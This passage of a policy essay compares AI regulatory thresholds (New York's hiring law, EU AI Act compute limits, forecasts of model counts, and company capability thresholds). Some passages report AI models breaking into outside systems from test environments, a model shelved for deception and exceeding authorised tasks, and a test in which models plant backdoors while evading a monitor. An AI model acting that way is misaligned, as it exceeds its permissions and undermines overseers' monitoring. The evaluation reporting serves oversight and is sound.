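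The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives an AI score the same weight as an interview can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply. The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a jobseeker would. They found audit results from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have used such tools, may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, or may have broken the law. An outsider can't tell which, so the study shows how little the public can learn from the law but not how many employers violated it.

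In a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Jobseekers rarely know that software has scored them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

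The EU's rules would close some of these gaps. A tool is high-risk if its score appreciably influences the decision, even if the score doesn't outweigh everything else. National authorities can also ask a provider for the reasoning behind an exemption, order it to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

A provider that wants to avoid attention has a reason to argue that its tool isn't a recruitment tool, and so falls outside the list of high-risk uses, rather than claim the exemption. Claiming the exemption requires it to register, and a regulator can then pick its entry for a random check. A provider that claims to be outside the list has no entry, so regulators would have to compare what companies are selling with the database to find it.

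The US federal government asks its agencies to list their ordinary uses of AI as well as their risky ones. Under a White House memo from April 2025, a use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and agencies must then test it and assess its impact. This label replaced two earlier ones, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies gave at least one of the earlier labels to about one in six of the more than 2,100 uses they reported in the 2024 inventory, which excludes the military and intelligence agencies.

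That share is close to the top of the Commission's range for Europe, but the agencies classified themselves, and some may have left the label off to avoid the extra work. An agency can also argue, as New York employers can, that a score was only one factor among several and so not the "principal basis" for a decision. Here, though, a journalist or auditor can read the public entries for the other five-sixths and question an agency that has left the label off a tool for deciding benefit claims.

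## Compute thresholds and the growing number of models above them

One attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer has much less room to argue about how much computation it used to train a model than an American agency has to argue about whether a score was the "principal basis" for a decision. But the figure in the law stays the same while training runs get bigger. According to *Trends in AI*, a page that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

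### Why lawmakers count operations

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are for models with unusually strong capabilities. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities before it exists, and they may discover some only after customers start using it. They know the amount of training computation much sooner, because they have to plan for the chips before training begins.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give another reason. Computation combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The usual rule of thumb is:

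training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A developer could use just as much computation to train a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather, and the guidelines exclude such models because they aren't general-purpose.

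### What each threshold requires

| Training computation | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | AI Act | Write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | AI Act | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and hacking |
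| Over 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Publish a report when releasing a new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Over 10^26 FLOP, with annual revenue above $500 million | California's SB 53 | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |

The lowest figure is only a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission raised it after a public consultation because the examples below the new figure were research models from universities and non-profits.

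SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same computation and revenue tests, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. The revenue test exempts a start-up that has raised enough money for one huge training run but has few customers, regardless of what its model can do. It therefore limits the burden on small companies rather than the danger to the public.

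A developer in California can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that SB 53 adds later retraining to the total. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed these thresholds. They used a database of notable models that Epoch AI maintains. A model qualifies if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users or set a record on a recognised test. The forecast has five steps:

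1. Estimate the total computation available for AI. The researchers assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two earlier estimates.
2. Set aside 40% for training models that companies release, falling to 30% in 2027. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. Assume that the year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training share.
4. Divide the training share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.
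5. Draw models at random until they use up the computation for their size, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

The table gives the median total at the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

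Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their predicted range. They had used data from those same years to build the model, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new data would be.

A second forecast starts from how much companies spend on their largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It then projects faster growth than they do, with about 80 models by 2028, a level their median doesn't reach until the end of that year. By early 2030, Epoch AI expects 235, with a range of 61 to 528 across its more cautious and more aggressive scenarios.

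The forecasts aren't independent, since both rely on the same database. Their totals also don't match what the AI Act covers. They would include a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, which is outside the Act, while a company that substantially modifies somebody else's model could have duties under the Act without being counted.

### How many models there are

Actual counts are less certain than the forecasts suggest. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but that Epoch couldn't rule out. Kumar and Manning's forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, so a count of 33 in mid-2025 is about what they expected.

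Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26, which another Epoch AI page lists as the largest known training run. Four more models would have had to pass 10^26 by the end of that year to reach Kumar and Manning's median of seven.

Many of these estimates are educated guesses. The researchers rate only nine of the 33 as high-precision, because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. For some models, the researchers estimated compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Their estimate for Claude 3 Opus using this method is 1.6 × 10^25, so an average-sized error could mean the true figure is below the threshold.

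Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a developer should have notified the Commission. The AI Act does require the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would also show how accurate the forecasts are.

The 33 models are less than 1% of the more than 3,700 in Epoch AI's full database, but they include most flagship models from the leading companies. A regulator therefore can't use the threshold to identify which flagship to worry about.

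### A threshold that moves

A law could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, rather than at a fixed number. Kumar and Manning give an example in which a regulator notes the largest model at the start of a three-month period. Extra duties would then apply to any model trained during those three months with at least a tenth as much computation. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models meeting this threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

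The count stays level because of how developers have divided their computation. In Kumar and Manning's data, models that are ten times larger receive about ten times as much computation in total. Each of those models also uses ten times as much, so there are about as many of them as there are of the smaller ones. If 15 new models a year have between a tenth and all of the computation of the largest, about 15 more have between a hundredth and a tenth. This gives a simple formula for a fixed threshold:

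new models above the threshold each year = 15 × log₁₀(largest training run ÷ threshold)

Suppose the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year. One threshold stays at 10^25, and the other is always a tenth of the largest run:

| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^25 | Moving threshold | New models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 15 | 10^25 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 25 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
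| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 36 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 46 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 15 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 57 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 15 |

After five years, about 180 models have exceeded the fixed threshold and 75 the moving one. Each year, about 10.5 more models exceed the fixed threshold than the year before (15 × log₁₀(5)). In Kumar and Manning's own forecast, that yearly increase is eight to ten, because they assume slower growth. The total therefore grows faster each year, but it doesn't double every few months as the computation does.

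A moving threshold would be harder for developers to follow. A company would need to know the size of its competitors' largest training run, which they may keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold in advance.

#### Dangerous models behind the frontier

The more serious objection is that a model doesn't become safe when somebody trains a bigger one. In the example, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in year 1 is above the moving threshold, but a model trained with the same amount in year 2 is below it, even though it will probably be more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms make training 1.8 to 5.3 times more efficient each year. The exempt model could therefore match one that would have needed up to about 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

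How much this matters depends on the danger. If a model helps criminals break into computer networks, defenders with a newer model may find and repair the weaknesses first. But newer models don't improve people's immune systems, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after frontier models reach a hundred times its compute.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, because no regulator can recall the copies. The best of them are six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. With fivefold annual growth, the largest training run takes about 17 months to become ten times larger. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore still cover a developer that used as much computation as the leaders had used seven months earlier, but not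 one that reached the same ability with much less.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls just below the EU's threshold, but after two years of algorithmic progress, a new model trained with that much compute could be as capable as an older one trained with 3 to 28 times as much. This is a reason to lower the threshold, even though the growing size of training runs is a reason to raise it. Wherever the threshold is set, regulators need a way to cover an unusually dangerous model that falls below it. The European Commission can do this by designating a model as a systemic risk based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

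### Ways out of the EU threshold

The AI Act only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer can try to rebut the presumption. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventeenth of what Grok 4 used:

1. The company estimates the computation before its main training run. Since the result is above the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
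2. With the notification, it can argue that its model won't be among the most advanced, and support this with forecasts of its test scores.
3. The Commission considers the evidence, including how far the computation exceeds the threshold. If it plans to reject the argument, it has to let the company respond first.
4. The company has all the duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

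The legal standard behind the compute threshold already changes over time. Systemic risk depends on capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission doesn't treat that as a fixed level. A company should therefore find it easier to win an exemption each year, as its model falls further behind. But the law describes such exemptions as exceptional. If they became routine, officials would have less time to supervise models because they would spend more of it deciding which ones to supervise.

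The Commission will not exempt a model because its developer has added safeguards, such as a better filter on dangerous questions, since in its view the risk remains and still needs managing. The US Forest Service, by contrast, can avoid an environmental impact statement by reducing a project's harm, for example by building a bridge. The Commission's rule prevents developers from gaining exemptions through the kind of weak promises that critics of the American practice complain about. It also means that the threshold itself gives developers no reason to add safeguards, although the duties that follow from crossing it do.

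#### Moving the number

The Commission must also change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The law's preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", and an update could raise or lower the number or add further thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The version of the law in force since July 2026 still has 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

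The Act entered into force in August 2024. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since then, the threshold would now have to be roughly 40 times higher, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, to be as close to them as it was then. Inflation has eroded the $10,000 reporting threshold for American banks far less in half a century.

Leaving the threshold unchanged may have been deliberate. Raising it to 4 × 10^26 would have exempted almost every model on Epoch AI's list, including several that companies had launched only about a year earlier.

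#### Models similar to earlier ones

Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate each model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that this isn't required if the developer has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or has tried and failed to find a suitable evaluator. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers needn't publish summaries of their safety reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

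The exception requires a comparison with a model that already complies with the Code. The comparison covers test scores and features such as the model's architecture, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code states that a developer usually has this information only about its own models, so the exception helps companies with several models, such as OpenAI or Google, much more than a newcomer releasing its first.

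Comparing a new model with one already assessed is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, much like tiering under NEPA. It fails if the new model differs in a way the comparison doesn't cover. For example, two models might both score 95% on a test of biological knowledge, while only one can order the materials and guide somebody through a failed experiment.

The Commission's definition of a model also avoids some repetition. Everything a developer builds from one large training run counts as the same model, before and after release. A company that updates its chatbot every month has to keep its risk assessment up to date, but it doesn't submit twelve separate models a year.

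### Who reads the reports

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and focused on systemic risk.

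That is more than the 12 developers on the list of large models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the list's 33 models. The AI Office can also write to companies whose models are below the threshold, so the number of letters doesn't show how many companies have models above it.

Some simple arithmetic shows whether the growing number of models is likely to overwhelm a regulator. Suppose it has 20 specialists who each spend 1,600 hours a year reviewing new models, or 32,000 hours in all:

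| New models in a year | Source of the figure | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Moving threshold, median | 2,133 |
| 32 | 10^25 FLOP in 2026, median | 1,000 |
| 48 | 10^25 FLOP in 2028, median | 667 |
| 105 | 10^25 FLOP in 2028, high forecast | 305 |

In the high forecast for 2028, a team of 20 would have nearly eight weeks of one person's time for each model. That is enough to read every report closely, and the caseload would be far lighter than that of Canada's old screenings. A team of two would have about 30 hours for each model, which is too little to do the same.

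Besides reading, a specialist who wants to know whether a developer's tests missed something has to run other tests, which takes expensive computers and skills that AI companies pay very well for. Specialists also have to look again at models already on the market when developers update them or report an incident. The work may come within a short period, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. Those include most of the 33, although companies have since retired some.

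The American states rely more on publication. Developers in California publish their own reports, and no official has to approve a model before its release. They report critical incidents to the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law creates a small office within the state's financial regulator. Whether anyone examines an ordinary safety report will therefore depend largely on researchers, journalists and competitors.

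More staff wouldn't help a regulator oversee a model it hasn't heard about. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The models were unreleased, and Huxiu sees a gap in the Act because its definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that internal models are exempt. The Commission's guidelines support this warning for models that a company intends to release, because the duty to manage risks begins at the start of the main training run. Forecasts based on public releases would miss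 a model that stays inside the company.

### Using computation only as a first filter

Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe computation as a good initial filter for finding models that deserve further scrutiny. On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to a closer look and not directly to the heaviest duties.

Training computation is easy to estimate, even before training begins, and a threshold based on it rules out nearly all models. But it can't rank the models that remain. Epoch AI couldn't estimate the training computation of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because these models also use a lot of computation while answering a question. The same training run can therefore support quite different abilities, depending on how long the model works on each answer.

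If the threshold is only a filter, there is less reason to raise it. The regulator would give the growing number of models above it a quick second check, as in the two-stage review of 950 projects, and could leave the threshold at 10^25 for years. Raising it makes more sense if the full set of duties automatically applies to every model above it, because then each harmless model is expensive for both its developer and the regulator.

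In the EU, the developer of a model above the compute threshold can ask the Commission to reconsider the model's classification, but must meet all the obligations while it waits. The Commission decides based on whether the model is among the most advanced. A model well behind the leaders could therefore be exempted even if it could help somebody make a weapon, unless the Commission used its separate power to designate the model. Finding such a model requires testing for the dangerous ability itself.

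## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, and their safety frameworks set out which ones call for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has treated every flagship Claude model since May 2025, and its smaller models since November 2025, as meeting its first threshold for biological weapons. No Claude model has met the next threshold, so neither threshold now helps identify the most dangerous Claude model.

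### How the companies define their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon | Filter dangerous requests and answers, control who gets exemptions, protect the model from theft |
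| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend the same protections to more kinds of biology work |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out serious sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how staff monitor it |
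| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, get outside review of its reports |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 is the stricter set that Anthropic now uses for CB-1. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in a few situations, for example if it is about to build a model that can automate research and the company clearly has no close competitor.

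Under the same rewrite, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, whichever thresholds they meet. A new model needs its own analysis only if it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed. This test works like a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, and it makes sense once nearly every model meets the fixed threshold.

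OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could create "unprecedented new pathways". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do harm before any customer has used it.

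Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company's staff look for early warning signs below each level, so they have time to plan stronger security and safeguards before a model reaches it.

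### Which models have met them

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises the results for each of its models. These are the flagships on general release:

| Released | Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | No threshold yet | No |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Yes | No | No |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No | No |
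| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | No |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | No |
| April and May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes | No | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No | No |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Yes | No | No |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Each "yes" means that Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that the model could really help somebody make a weapon. The table has no column for cyber attacks because Anthropic's policy has never had a formal threshold for them.

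The Hub covers 21 models released since February 2025, counting the Fable and Mythos versions of the same model separately. Eighteen of them got the safeguards for known weapons, including all 15 released since November 2025. The last model without them was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and its successor, Haiku 5.5, got them a year later. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's flagship since November 2026, also has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

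At least at one leading company, almost all new models meet this threshold. That doesn't make it a bad threshold, because a small, cheap model that can do what worried Anthropic about Opus 4 needs the same protection, however common the ability has become.

OpenAI's models have followed the same pattern. The company first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Between those releases, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. Later, even GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, was High in both areas, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*.

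No model has met Anthropic's second biology threshold, but one has now reached OpenAI's upper level. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) calls the model "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". For now, that label distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's earlier models, which "High" could no longer do, but it will stop doing so if Astra's successors all reach Critical as well.

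### When nobody can rule it out

A company can show that a model is safe by giving it a test that any dangerous model would pass. If the model fails, the company can rule out the danger. This still worked in May 2025, when Anthropic released two models on the same day. It had asked volunteers to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon:

| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 |
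| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 |

Partly because of this trial, Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

Newer models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly. When it introduced the new policy in February, Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". A pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in.

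The precaution then passes from one model to the next:

1. Anthropic can't rule out that Opus 4 meets the threshold, so it applies the safeguards.
2. A later model does at least as well on the tests.
3. Anthropic applies the safeguards to that model too, because it is as capable as a model that already has them.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as meeting the threshold because the model is "broadly as capable as previous models we have conservatively treated" that way. Eighteen models have been given this label, but Anthropic said when assessing Fable 5.1 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes".

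Companies can easily defend taking precautions before they have proof that a model is dangerous, because that proof might come from an attack. However, a warning issued without proof is less persuasive. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

OpenAI used the same rule for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. The system card at launch said the model had reached Critical.

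#### Why the upper thresholds stay empty

Anthropic applies the rule differently to its upper thresholds. Before February 2026, a model met the company's first threshold for automated research if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher there. Opus 4.6 got top marks on most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its researchers. None thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months, so the company decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

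On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It met the threshold's requirements anyway by publishing a report on sabotage risk. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model meets only if it can replace the whole research staff or help double the pace of progress.

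Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, well short of the 85% that the company thinks a model able to replace them would score. There is now a wide gap between what Claude can do and the next threshold that would require stricter safeguards. The company's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

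The threshold for novel weapons also changed. In April 2026, it covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May, a model meets it only if it can substitute for a world-leading specialist. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic considers this change a clarification.

In June, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 placed the underlying model below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The April threshold had similar wording but also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the newer one includes weapons about as destructive. The change made the threshold harder to meet in one way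 and easier in another, and an outsider can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have met the old one.

The missing label may not have mattered much for safety. The policy's plan for a model that can help with novel weapons is to extend the existing protections to more biology work, and Anthropic did this for Fable 5 anyway. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

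### Same label, different models

Anthropic released three models in September and October 2026 that have the same labels but are quite different:

| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novel weapons | No | No | No |
| Biology safeguards | As for Opus 5 | As for Opus 5 | Broader, with limits on research that could also have harmful uses |
| Anthropic's capability index | Well below Opus 5.5 | 167.93 | 169.12 |
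| Success at a secret task on one test | 6% | Lower than Opus 5.5 | 49% |

In the last row's test, the model tries to do something harmful, such as planting a backdoor in a computer system, while working on an ordinary job. An automated monitor watches but can't read the model's reasoning. Haiku's low score partly reflects how often it declined to try, so the test measures willingness as well as skill. Anthropic caught Opus 5.5 almost every time when the monitor could read its reasoning.

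Readers can learn as little about these models from the labels alone as air travellers learned from an alert that was always orange. The safeguards are more informative, because Anthropic gave the broader set only to the model it considered more capable in biology. The company's own risk estimate is also more informative, because it changed in August 2026. Anthropic raised the risk of Claude behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

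Comparisons with an earlier model also help, but the company chooses which ones to put first. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the first model to reach Critical for cyber attacks. Both can be true, because Astra may refuse more harmful requests than Sol and still do far more damage if somebody gets past the refusals.

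#### Safeguards that apply to everything

A capability threshold that no longer distinguishes between models can still protect people by triggering safeguards. Anthropic says its policy gave it a reason to develop better filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons, which it now uses on every new model. Someone planning an attack will look for the least protected model, so leaving the filters off a capable small model would defeat the purpose of having them on the flagship.

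Safeguards can also improve while the rating stays the same. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete realistic hacking tasks. The attacker completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which had no filters to block such requests, and with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which did, but it completed 5% with Fable 5. All four models had the same rating for biological weapons, and Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking, so a reader could find this result only in the text.

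Much of the burden of false alarms falls on biologists, because a filter can't easily distinguish a vaccine researcher from somebody planning an attack. Fable 5 launched with a near-total block on biology questions, which Anthropic later narrowed. Accuracy matters more when companies apply a precaution to every model, because false alarms then affect users of all of them.

### How good the documents are

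The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the best overall grade. OpenAI led on risk assessment, with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all failed. Mistral came last, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules. The EU's AI Office couldn't enforce those rules until August, so the July grades show how little the rules achieved before then.

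The index grades whole companies, including their research and governance, so a good grade doesn't mean a particular system card is sound. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is closer to a test of disclosure. The average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers also changed the questions.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence that the model can't substitute for a leading weapons specialist. Most of this evidence came from people who worked with the model and found that it lacked good ideas and judgement. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was from May, four months before the release.

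Relying on experts isn't necessarily a weakness, since the threshold is about judgement, but it is slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic used only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 because the model wasn't at the frontier. On part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA, Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had other reasons to consider Haiku less dangerous, such as its difficulty with long research tasks, but the result shows that a single automated score can rank models poorly.

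#### Recycled text in system cards

System cards are long, and a new one now appears every few weeks. In June, a blogger's review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the last few "very similar documents" and skipped the parts that had hardly changed. By September, the card for the next version had more than 200 pages, and the same blogger's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focused on the changes.

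The shorter summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub reuse some text. Those for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 contain an identical sentence reporting that the company has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. If that was true in all three cases, repeating it did no harm. Anthropic also changed the wording where needed, calling Opus 5 "more capable" than earlier models with the biology label and Opus 5.5 "as capable".

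Other passages look like careless copying. The summary for Sonnet 5 attributes its results to the system card for "Claude 4.8". The summary for Mythos 5 describes how the model performed in two simulated campaigns to manipulate voters. Part of that description reappears in the summary for Fable 5.1, under a heading about coding. It still names Mythos 5 as the model but doesn't mention the campaigns. These are small mistakes on a web page, and the full cards may be more accurate, but apparently nobody checked the page closely before publishing it.

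Researchers could study the cards as Hileman and colleagues studied gas pipelines, by looking for pairs with similar text and different risks. They would need a measure of each model's risk, comparable to the miles of unstable ground in the pipeline study. Scores from tests that still separate models, or the results of expert trials, would be better than the official labels, which are nearly all the same. The researchers would also have to allow for real similarity, since two Claude models released a month apart have more in common than two pipelines in different states.

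### Decisions that tests changed

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who would use it for defence. The company said this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It acted on its test results in an area where it had no formal threshold.

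In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of how the model behaved. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

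This is better evidence of an effect than exists for most regimes, because OpenAI gave up a planned release date. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks. Outsiders also can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision compared with other considerations, such as OpenAI's reputation after its models broke into another firm's systems that summer.

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules. The 2025 version defined Critical capability but did not yet specify how to respond to it, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

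### Safety cases

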